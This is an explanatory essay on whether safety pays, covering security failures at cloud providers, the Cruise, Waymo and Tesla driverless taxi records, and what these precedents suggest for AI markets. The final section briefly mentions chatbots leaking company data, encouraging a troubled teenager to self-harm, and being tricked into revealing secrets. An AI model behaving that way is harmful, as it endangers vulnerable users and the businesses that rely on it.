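Google doesn't publish its revenue from security, but the prices it has paid for security companies give some idea of what it expects to earn. It bought Mandiant, which investigates cyberattacks, for $5.4 billion in 2022. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, whose software finds dangerous mistakes in how customers have set up their cloud systems, including systems on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Under the shared-responsibility model, customers are responsible for avoiding such mistakes, and providers can sell them tools to help.

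This gives providers a reason to keep some protection out of the basic product. Microsoft used to charge extra for some of the activity logs that customers need to spot an intruder. In 2023, after hackers read US officials' email and the government complained, it agreed to provide more of them free. A cloud customer may not find out which logs are missing until it needs them, whereas Ford's customers in 1956 could see whether a car had the optional seat belts.

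### What certificates are worth now

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have ISO 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP approval. A provider needs these to compete with them, but they don't help a buyer choose among the three, just as air bags didn't help a buyer choose a car once every car had them. In the 2016 survey that Channel Insider describes, 53.6% of respondents gave distrust of the provider as a reason for turning down a cloud service, and 45.8% gave a lack of encryption.

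A certificate can still win business for a small software company whose direct competitors have none. The advantage lasts until those competitors get one too, and the company has to pay for an audit every year. Large providers can spread the audit fee over far more sales, so the certification requirement probably helps them keep smaller rivals out.

Cloud providers have since begun to compete over protecting data from foreign access, the fear that audits did least to settle. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate cloud for European customers, based in Germany and with its own management. It still belongs to an American company, which European providers cite as a reason to choose them instead.

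## What cloud providers lost after security failures

American cloud companies seem to have lost few customers after four well-known security failures since 2013. The first was a leak about US government surveillance, and the others were thefts of data from Amazon's, Microsoft's and Snowflake's customers. Revenue kept growing after all four, although a small loss would be hard to see in companies growing so fast.

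### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about PRISM, the agency's program for obtaining data from American internet companies. Foreign customers blamed the US government, but they also had reason to distrust any provider that had to obey it.

Two forecasts of the damage soon followed. ITIF (2013), a technology policy institute in Washington, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue by 2016. According to Forrester, the higher figure assumed that they would lose 20% of the foreign revenue open to them. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the loss to IT service providers as high as $180 billion, or a quarter of their revenue, but only if customers' worries about spying outweighed the value they saw in the cloud.

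Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Annual growth fell from 69% in 2013 to 49% in 2014, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft were cutting prices that year, and growth was back at 70% in 2015. By 2023, three American providers had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing and software platforms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

Providers might have grown faster without the leak, but nobody can measure how much faster. In 2015 ITIF said the cost to American technology companies as a whole would probably far exceed $35 billion. Some customers did leave, including the German government, which ended a contract with Verizon in 2014 because of the disclosures, though that contract was for telephone and internet service rather than cloud computing.

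### Capital One and Snowflake

In July 2019 Capital One, the bank that had praised the security of Amazon's cloud, disclosed that an intruder had copied data on about 106 million people from its systems there. The intruder had once worked for Amazon, but got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. Regulators fined Capital One $80 million, and it paid $190 million to settle a customer lawsuit. Amazon paid no fine, though two senators asked for an investigation of the company.

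Capital One's shares fell about 6% the next day, a loss of roughly $2.7 billion. Amazon's cloud revenue growth slowed from 37% to 35% in the following quarter, but it had already been slowing from 45% at the end of 2018. Capital One moved further into Amazon's cloud and closed its last data center in 2020.

Snowflake stores and analyzes companies' data on the large providers' clouds. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of as many as 165 of its customers, including AT&T and Ticketmaster. Snowflake said that nobody had broken into its own systems and that the affected accounts lacked a second login step. Its product revenue grew 34% in the quarter before the news and 30%, 29% and 28% in the next three. Before the thefts, Snowflake had forecast growth of only 22% for the year, so the slowdown is poor evidence that customers left.

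### The theft of officials' email from Microsoft

Microsoft could not blame its customers as easily. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, examined serious incidents for the US government. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the theft "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The hackers had a digital signing key that let them pass as legitimate users. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government and business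 email too.

The theft succeeded partly because Microsoft had put reliability ahead of security. It used to replace these keys by hand, but stopped after a large outage in 2021 and had not finished automating the process. The Board found that other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. It also criticized Microsoft for not discovering the theft itself. The State Department noticed it, using activity logs it paid extra for.

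Microsoft then misinformed its customers. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, but soon found that it had no evidence for an essential part. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material" and corrected them only in March 2024, after repeated questions. By the end of the review, it still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Meanwhile it had disclosed a separate intrusion by Russian intelligence into its executives' email.

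The Board recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features until it had made substantial security improvements. Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In May 2024, a month after the Board's report, it expanded the initiative and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. By April 2025 it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the initiative, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Assuming each engineer costs $200,000 a year, that is about $6.2 billion. The extra cost may be much lower, because some of those engineers would have worked on security anyway.

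### Microsoft's sales before and after

The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY24 Q2*, *Earnings Release FY25 Q2* and *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. Growth is measured from a year earlier, and revenue growth excludes the effect of exchange-rate changes. "Seats" are business users with paid subscriptions to Microsoft's office software, which usually includes email.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Revenue growth | Seat growth | Event |
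|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2022 | $27.1 billion | 29% | 12% | |
| Jan–Mar 2023 | $28.5 billion | 25% | 11% | |
| Apr–Jun 2023 | $30.3 billion | 23% | 11% | Theft |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | $31.8 billion | 23% | 10% | Disclosure |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | $33.7 billion | 22% | 9% | |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | $35.2 billion | 23% | 8% | |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | $36.9 billion | 23% | 7% | Board's report |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | $38.9 billion | 22% | 8% | |
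| Oct–Dec 2024 | $40.9 billion | 21% | 7% | |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $59.3 billion | 27% | 6% | |

Adjusted for currency, revenue growth slowed before the disclosure and then held almost steady. Unadjusted growth rose from 21% to 24% just after the disclosure, mostly because the dollar weakened.

Seat growth is the better test, because the hackers read email. It fell from 11% to 7% in a year, partly because Microsoft was growing from a larger base, but customers were also adding fewer seats. As a share of the total at the end of 2022, they added about 11% that year, 9% in 2023 and less than 8% in 2024. The most likely reason is that most large employers already had the software. But if Microsoft had lost 1% of its seats because of the theft, growth would have been only about a percentage point lower, which would be hard to distinguish from a slowdown that had already begun.

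Demand for AI could also hide a loss of customers. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, grew 33% in July–September 2024, and Microsoft's *Intelligent Cloud* attributes 12 points of that to AI services. Two quarters later growth was again 33%, but AI services contributed 16 points, according to Microsoft. The contribution from the rest of Azure therefore fell from 21 points to 17. Customers trimming their bills could explain that fall just as well as distrust could.

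In May 2024 Google cited the Board's report when it offered discounts to organizations that switched to its email. No large customer seems to have announced that it was leaving Microsoft because of the theft. The State Department reportedly began spreading its systems among more suppliers but kept using Microsoft. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced in April 2024 that it would move about 30,000 government computers off Microsoft's office software. The state had been planning the move for years, mainly to depend less on foreign suppliers and to save money.

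Microsoft's cloud business is now growing faster than it was before the theft. Its cloud revenue in July–September 2026 was $63.9 billion, up 31% excluding currency changes (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*). Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, the first quarterly figure Microsoft has given for it (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

### What share prices show

Few event studies look at cloud companies alone. Parameswaran, Venkatesan and Gupta (2013), in *Cloud Computing Security Announcements*, found that news of a cloud breach lowered the share prices of both the breached company and its competitors. This suggests that investors at the time feared a breach would put customers off the cloud in general. But shares also fell when companies announced new security measures, so investors may have disliked any reminder of the risk, or expected the measures to cost more than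 they would earn.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Marechal, Celeny and colleagues) covers incidents at companies in general from 2012 to 2022. Across all types of incident, it found no statistically significant effect on market value after correcting for the extra volatility that such news causes and for the tendency of shares to move together. But data breaches lowered a company's value by an average of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. That is about the same percentage as an airline's shares lost on the day of a crash.

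Clare and Coggeshall (2026), in *Discerning Cyber Risk*, argue that the damage lasts much longer than a few days. In the months after an incident, the average loss relative to other shares peaked at 8.5% for financial companies and 8.3% for health care companies, according to ISS-Corporate's *Cyber Risk*. These peaks are larger than the average loss over the whole period. ISS also sells cyber risk scores for companies, so it benefits if investors worry about cyber risk.

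An event study could easily miss a large loss at Microsoft. The company was worth about $3.1 trillion when the Board's report came out. If the unexplained part of its daily share price movements has a standard deviation of 1%, the shares would have to fall by about 2%, or $62 billion, before we could distinguish the fall from chance. They moved by less than 1% the next day, so investors could have expected Microsoft to lose $10 billion without an event study detecting it.

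### Why customers stayed

One explanation for these small losses is that customers took the blame. Under the shared-responsibility model, Capital One was responsible for its firewall and Snowflake's customers for their passwords, so another provider would not necessarily have protected them better. This cannot explain why Microsoft lost so little after the 2023 theft, which was Microsoft's fault.

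Switching costs better explain why customers stay after a security failure. A company that moves to another cloud has to copy its data, rewrite software that depends on the old provider's services, retrain its staff and pay for both clouds during the move. In 2025 Britain's competition regulator found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch each year.

For many customers, switching providers after a breach would not be worth the cost. Suppose a company would lose $50 million in a breach and now estimates its yearly risk at 2% instead of 1%. Moving to a provider with a 1% risk would save it an expected $500,000 a year, so a $10 million move would take 20 years to pay for itself. The company might still put its next project on a rival's cloud, which would reduce its current provider's growth without counting as a lost customer.

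Cloud customers also have few large providers to choose from, much as airlines have mainly Boeing and Airbus. Amazon and Microsoft together have about half the market, according to Actuarial Review. But some of the alternatives to Microsoft had better security. Google, Amazon and Oracle all told the Board about protections that would have made a theft like the one at Microsoft harder. So a lack of good alternatives probably mattered less than the cost of switching to them.

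The US government seems to have had as much trouble leaving Microsoft as any other customer. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that federal reviewers could not vouch for the security of one of the company's main government cloud products because Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects sensitive data. The government approved the product anyway. In FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026), a former White House official argued that a recent Microsoft outage showed how dependent the government had become on the company.

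Outages cost providers little too, partly because of their contracts. Under Amazon's standard terms for rented servers, a customer that pays $100,000 a month and loses service for 12 hours can claim a credit of about $30,000, however much business it lost. An Amazon outage in October 2025 lasted up to 12 hours and affected more than 70,000 organizations. Estimates of the insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million. Microsoft had an outage nine days later. Growth at Azure, its cloud business, was 39% that quarter, compared with 40% the quarter before.

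A breach can even help large suppliers. Gandal and Moore (2026) found that companies that had been attacked increased their use of security products from large and "platform" vendors more than other companies did. Microsoft's large security business may therefore earn money from the fear that follows attacks, including some on its own systems.

### Did buyers or governments change providers' behavior?

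Providers did improve their security after these incidents, although they lost few customers. The threat of losing them may have been enough.

The response to Snowden is good evidence of pressure from buyers, because the US government did not want providers to make its surveillance harder. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft hurried to encrypt the data moving between their data centers. In 2015 Microsoft also announced a cloud in Germany, with Deutsche Telekom controlling access so that an American court could not easily reach the data. European courts were partly responsible for this move, because they had just struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The German cloud cost more than the ordinary one and offered fewer services. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018, apparently because too few of the many Europeans worried about American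 surveillance would pay extra to avoid it.

Snowflake probably also acted mainly for its customers. Within two months of the thefts, it let administrators require a second login step for all their users. It then made the step standard for new accounts and announced that it would phase out password-only logins. Senators had written to the company, but no regulator ordered these changes.

Microsoft responded more clearly to pressure from the government than to pressure from its customers. Customers had always had an interest in free security logs and an accurate account of the theft, but Microsoft expanded its free logs only after federal officials pressed it to, and corrected its account only after the Board asked repeatedly. The government was also a large customer, so Microsoft may have feared losing its contracts as well as facing new rules.

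Some of that pressure has since gone. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025 and that their seats are still empty. Microsoft has continued its security program, and its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says AI now helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster. If government pressure had been the only reason for the program, Microsoft could have let it lapse, though publishing a progress report takes far less work than the engineering it describes. When Microsoft's email service failed worldwide for most of a day in November 2026, the company investigated the failure itself.

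## Driverless taxis: Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

Driverless taxis are another test of whether safety sells, with software as the driver and the passenger as the customer. Three American companies have handled safety differently. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, lost its California permits after an accident it did not fully disclose. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes detailed crash statistics, and Tesla publishes much less. Waymo's safety record has probably helped it with regulators, but there is little evidence that passengers choose it because it crashes less.

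### Cruise: the accident and the concealment

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety* reports that the DMV did so on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

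Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. According to Cruise, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and did not find that anyone had meant to deceive regulators in the briefings on October 3. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but technical problems interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that the firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Smith (2024), a law scholar, points out that the firm's clients also included General Motors (GM) and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

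The written evidence was worse for Cruise. In U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors announced that the company would pay $500,000 and avoid trial if it kept to an agreement. Most of the direct penalties were for concealment, but they were small:

| Payment | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The accident |
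| NHTSA penalty | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal criminal case | $500,000 | False report |
| California utilities commission penalty | $112,500 | Withholding information |

The suspension cost Cruise far more than these payments, and it is harder to attribute to one cause. Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the accident and lost them 11 days after the DMV received the full video. The timing suggests concealment mattered a great deal, but the video also showed regulators for the first time how dangerously the car had behaved.

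The DMV may have been right about safety too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the crash-test institute IIHS, counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. Cruise said its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. If that is right, it had about eight such crashes per million miles, compared with 2.4 for human drivers in the San Francisco area. Cruise drove mainly on dense city streets, which would explain part of the difference.

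Passengers had little chance to react, because Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had been losing billions before the accident, but it also lost a year to the suspension while Waymo kept growing. Waymo's driverless cars covered 13.5 million miles in San Francisco in 2024, up from 70,000 in 2022, so the accident did not turn the city's passengers against driverless taxis in general.

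### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company with driverless cars. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked. Police records count crashes of human-driven cars in much the same way.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common on dense city streets. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, since drivers fail to report about 32% of them to the police. If police record 68 injury crashes, Waymo assumes 100 took place.

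By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The ranges in the last column follow from its crash counts and treat the benchmark as exact:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
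| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The last row compares three Waymo crashes with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the rate Teoh and colleagues give, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over that distance.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% with the correction.

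### Outside checks and criticism

Teoh and colleagues avoided that correction by reading the reports of 736 crashes and keeping only those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (range 68% to 89%).

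The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS researchers use 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where it operates, whereas the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, and the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer, based on only about five crashes. Waymo's weighting is probably fairer to a taxi that spends its time downtown.

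Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes the IIHS researchers studied were unoccupied. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious crashes of all driverless operators, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which one opened fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, but the injury figures are still biased.

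Others object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that this standard is too low. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful driver would gain less by switching to a Waymo than the figures suggest. Waymo cites insurance data covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than even recent human-driven models. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars, but it doesn't exclude drunk, tired or distracted drivers.

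The IIHS study is the best outside evidence, but it isn't fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage data and lists IIHS's chief research officer among its research partners. The data end in 2024, before Waymo carried passengers on freeways, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies.

### Who rides, and what they pay

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

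In California, Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator figures cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to correct software that let them pass stopped school buses. Federal investigators opened a case on a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes protests over animals that Waymos had killed. New passengers more than replaced any who left over that year's incidents.

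Passengers reacted more visibly to a change in the service. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July 2026. In July and August, Californians took about 9% fewer rides a week than in June. Rides rose 24% in September as freeway access returned. The number of cars and the season also changed, but the pattern is consistent with passengers caring about how long a trip takes.

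Fares are the closest thing to a measure of willingness to pay. In spring 2025 Obi, a price-comparison app, found that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Many people were therefore paying almost $5 more for a Waymo than for an Uber.

Safety could justify only part of the extra fare. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. The average Waymo ride in California in the summer of 2026 was 4.25 miles, and a human driver's chance of a fatal crash over that distance is about 1 in 11 million. Even if every such crash killed the passenger, removing the risk would be worth $1.33 per ride at $14.2 million per statistical life. Preventing serious injuries might add a little over a dollar, if each is valued at about a tenth of a death. The total is about $2.50, half the extra fare. This overstates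 the benefit to the passenger because many of the victims would be in other cars or on foot.

The price difference then shrank to $2.22 by the end of 2025, when Obi's figures were $19.69 for Waymo and $17.47 for Uber. Waymo had not become less safe, so much of the earlier premium must have had another cause, such as novelty or a shortage of Waymos. Uber's fares may also have been unusually high over the holidays. Tips complicate both comparisons, because some Uber passengers tip their drivers and a Waymo has no driver to tip.

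Many passengers like having no driver. Waymo quotes a teenager who enjoyed playing loud music with nobody else in the car. Others may feel safer without a stranger at the wheel, regardless of crash rates. A survey that asked only whether passengers chose Waymo for "safety" would mix up this feeling with concern about crashes. It would need to ask separately about crashes, drivers, privacy and novelty.

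Waymo's premium subscription offers convenience. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes a plan with priority matching, free cancellations and ride credits. Waymo could hardly make safety a paid extra, because that would mean giving non-subscribers a more dangerous ride.

Human drivers seem to be losing some business to Waymo. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Los Angeles drivers have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. The decline is consistent with passengers switching to Waymo, but it doesn't show why they switched, and other changes in the market could have reduced drivers' earnings.

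### Tesla's disclosures

Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Regulators were asking about traffic violations within days, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla later launched the Cybercab, a car designed for driverless service. It crashed eight times in its first two months (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026).

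Eight crashes are hard to interpret without the mileage. Over 1 million miles, the rate would be eight per million miles, not far above the 6.0 that Waymo reported in California in summer 2026, counting any contact. Over 250,000 miles, it would be 32. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only one that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a rate.

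The details of each report also matter. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report in which a Tesla taxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. For years Tesla had such descriptions withheld as confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether a report described a pothole or a collision.

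Tesla publishes safety figures for Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, and says cars using it have far fewer major collisions than human drivers. A human supervises that software, so the figures don't show how safe the driverless taxis are. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a Tesla critic's blog, argues that crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven in both the supervised cars and the taxis.

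Tesla competes on price instead. At the end of 2025, Obi put Tesla's average fare in the San Francisco area at $8.17, less than half of Waymo's, though Tesla's cars had human drivers supervising them and passengers waited longer. Waymo kept growing despite its higher fares. If Tesla picked passengers up as quickly as Waymo and without a driver, the difference in fares would be a better test of what passengers will pay for a published safety record.

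### Riders or permits?

Waymo's safety record is most likely to have mattered to regulators in California. In August 2026 the state's utilities commission let the company expand to 18 counties, despite what CBT News calls a "string of recent recalls". The approval came a few weeks after the IIHS study, but Waymo had applied before the study came out. The record probably made approval easier to defend, though the commission does not require a company to show that it is safer than human drivers.

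Texas let Tesla carry passengers in 2025 without any published safety comparison. Texas did not require a good safety record, and having one gave a company no obvious advantage with the state.

More than 100,000 people rode with Waymo in Houston between February and August 2026, while the service was still limited to those who had signed up. Waymo's published safety comparison doesn't cover Houston, so these passengers rode without waiting for local evidence. Some may have trusted Waymo's record in other cities, but nobody has measured how many would have stayed away without that record.

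## What the precedents suggest for AI

A driverless taxi mostly endangers the people on the road with it, but other AI products can cause more kinds of harm. A chatbot may leak a company's data, encourage a troubled teenager to self-harm, or help an attacker hurt thousands of strangers. The evidence from cars, aviation and cloud computing suggests that customers will punish a company much more for leaks than for harm to strangers. Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this prediction, though nearly all of them have other explanations.

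### Who draws on cars and aviation

Salesforce, which sells business software, tells the AI industry that "safety sells" and gives seat belts as an example. By its own account, people resisted seat belts at first, and federal and state laws changed their expectations. The example supports regulation better than it supports the claim that safety sells. Salesforce also writes that consumers will pay a bit more for a product they trust to be safe, but it gives no prices.

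Will Hunt used aviation more carefully in a 2020 report for the University of California, Berkeley. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found a gentle "race to the top" on safety. Companies were trying AI on maintenance and route planning before trusting it with flight controls. Hunt cited the 737 MAX as proof that mistakes are expensive, and found little evidence that competition would make aviation companies careless with automation.

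Hunt's finding applies to AI inside aircraft, which regulators have to approve. Most of Boeing's losses from the MAX crashes came from the grounding, so a company has less to lose from an accident if no regulator can take its product out of service.

Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, wants AI companies to copy the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. American airlines, unions and government agencies set it up in 1997, and decided early on that airlines would share safety data rather than compete on safety. AI companies could probably learn faster this way, but a company that tells its rivals how it fixed a dangerous fault gives up an advantage over them. Sharing doesn't always hurt a firm's reputation, since Volvo gave away its seat belt design and still got the credit for it.

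Gioino uses aviation to argue that Anthropic should talk about safety less. By the 1930s, airlines kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these could remind people of crashes. Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones. Gioino accepts that business buyers may take such warnings as a sign of diligence, so the argument applies mainly to the general public.

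Others doubt that the precedents carry over at all. Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* points out that the physics of a car crash never changes, while attackers study each new defense and look for a way around it. AI companies face both kinds of problem. Engineers can find and correct the reason a model misreads contracts, much as they would correct a faulty cargo door. But someone who tricks the model into revealing company secrets will look for another trick after each repair. A score for resisting such tricks could therefore go out of date much faster than a crash-test rating.

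*What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives*, by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, notes that AI, unlike aviation, had no safety legislation. California has since passed a law that requires developers of powerful AI to disclose how they try to prevent catastrophes, but disclosure alone does not keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Five conditions

Customers are most likely to reward a safer seller if they bear the harm themselves, can see which product is safer, can switch to it, and can rely on an outside test. It also matters whether the law keeps the worst sellers out. The table shows roughly how far earlier markets met these conditions.

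| Market | Buyer bears the harm | Buyer can see the difference | Buyer can switch | Outside test | Rules exclude the worst sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cars | Mostly | Partly, through ratings | Yes, at the next purchase | Yes, with grades | Since the late 1960s |
| Airline tickets | Yes | Rarely | On busy routes | None that ranks airlines for passengers | Yes |
| Airliners | As a financial loss | Partly, with expert staff | Slowly | Certification, without grades | Yes |
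| Cloud computing | Mostly as a financial loss | Rarely | Slowly | Audits, without grades | For some customers |

The new-car market comes closest to meeting all five conditions, and a crash-test award there raised a model's sales by about 11%. Airline passengers have even more at stake, but they can't tell which airline is safer, and airlines don't advertise safety to them. Cloud customers got audits that didn't grade providers, which helped make security a requirement for entering the market. Four markets are too few to show how much each condition matters.

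Rules can work against a firm that wants to sell safety. They remove the worst products and leave less difference between the others, as happened with air bags. But rules can also make failure far more expensive, as the grounding did for Boeing.

### Three kinds of harm from AI

AI harms differ most in who suffers them:

| Harm | Buyer bears it | Buyer can see the difference | Buyer can switch | Outside test | Rules exclude the worst sellers |
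|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leak or error hurts a business customer | Mostly | Errors often, leaks rarely | Fairly easily | Some public benchmarks | Rarely |
| A chatbot harms a vulnerable user | Yes, with the family | Rarely | Harder for someone attached to it | Few that buyers know of | Mostly lawsuits afterward |
| AI harms many people who bought nothing | Hardly | Rarely | Yes, but with little reason to | Few that buyers know of | Rarely |

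AI leaks and errors that harm a business customer resemble failures in cloud computing. The customer loses money, has staff who can question suppliers closely, and may refuse to consider a supplier that lacks the audits it requires. Switching AI providers is often easier than switching cloud providers, because a company can send some of its work to another AI model without moving all its data. An AI provider might therefore lose more customers after a serious failure than Microsoft did after the 2023 email theft.

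The closest precedent for a chatbot harming a vulnerable user is the car market before 1966. A lonely teenager may underestimate the danger of a chatbot, as many drivers underestimate the danger of driving. Parents might pay for a safer chatbot, but they often don't choose which one their child uses or see the conversations. If the comparison holds, few users will leave after a tragedy, and the company will lose more money in court than from lost customers, as Ford did over the Pinto.

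The Cruise accident is the best comparison for harm to people who bought nothing, because the victim was not a customer and regulators reacted before passengers could. A much larger disaster could cause losses greater than any company can pay. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so 100,000 deaths would amount to a loss of $1.42 trillion. Anthropic was worth nearly $965 billion in June 2026, so its shareholders would bear only part of that loss even if a court ordered the company to pay for all of it.

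Even for ordinary errors, the company that builds an AI model may spend too little on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when there is little safety data, and β is how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. If β is 0.5, halving the extra cost takes four times as much data.

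Each firm has a strong reason to pay for safety training, because lower costs let it take business from its rivals. Some of that gain is the rivals' loss, so the firms together spend more than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for its training before it negotiates fees, and so gets only part of the benefit. If $6 million of training would save its customers $10 million, but the provider could capture only half of that saving, it would not do the training, even though everyone together would be $4 million better off.

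In the model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. The main version also assumes that the provider's reputation doesn't suffer when a customer's chatbot misbehaves, so it probably understates how careful a well-known company would be.

### What businesses buy

People who argue that safety sells in AI usually cite Anthropic's sales to businesses. According to figures the companies gave investors in 2025, Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from companies whose software uses its models, and OpenAI earned $2.9 billion the same way. By August 2026, Anthropic's reported annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). A Menlo Ventures survey estimated Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, but Menlo invests in Anthropic,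 and OpenAI disputes the numbers.

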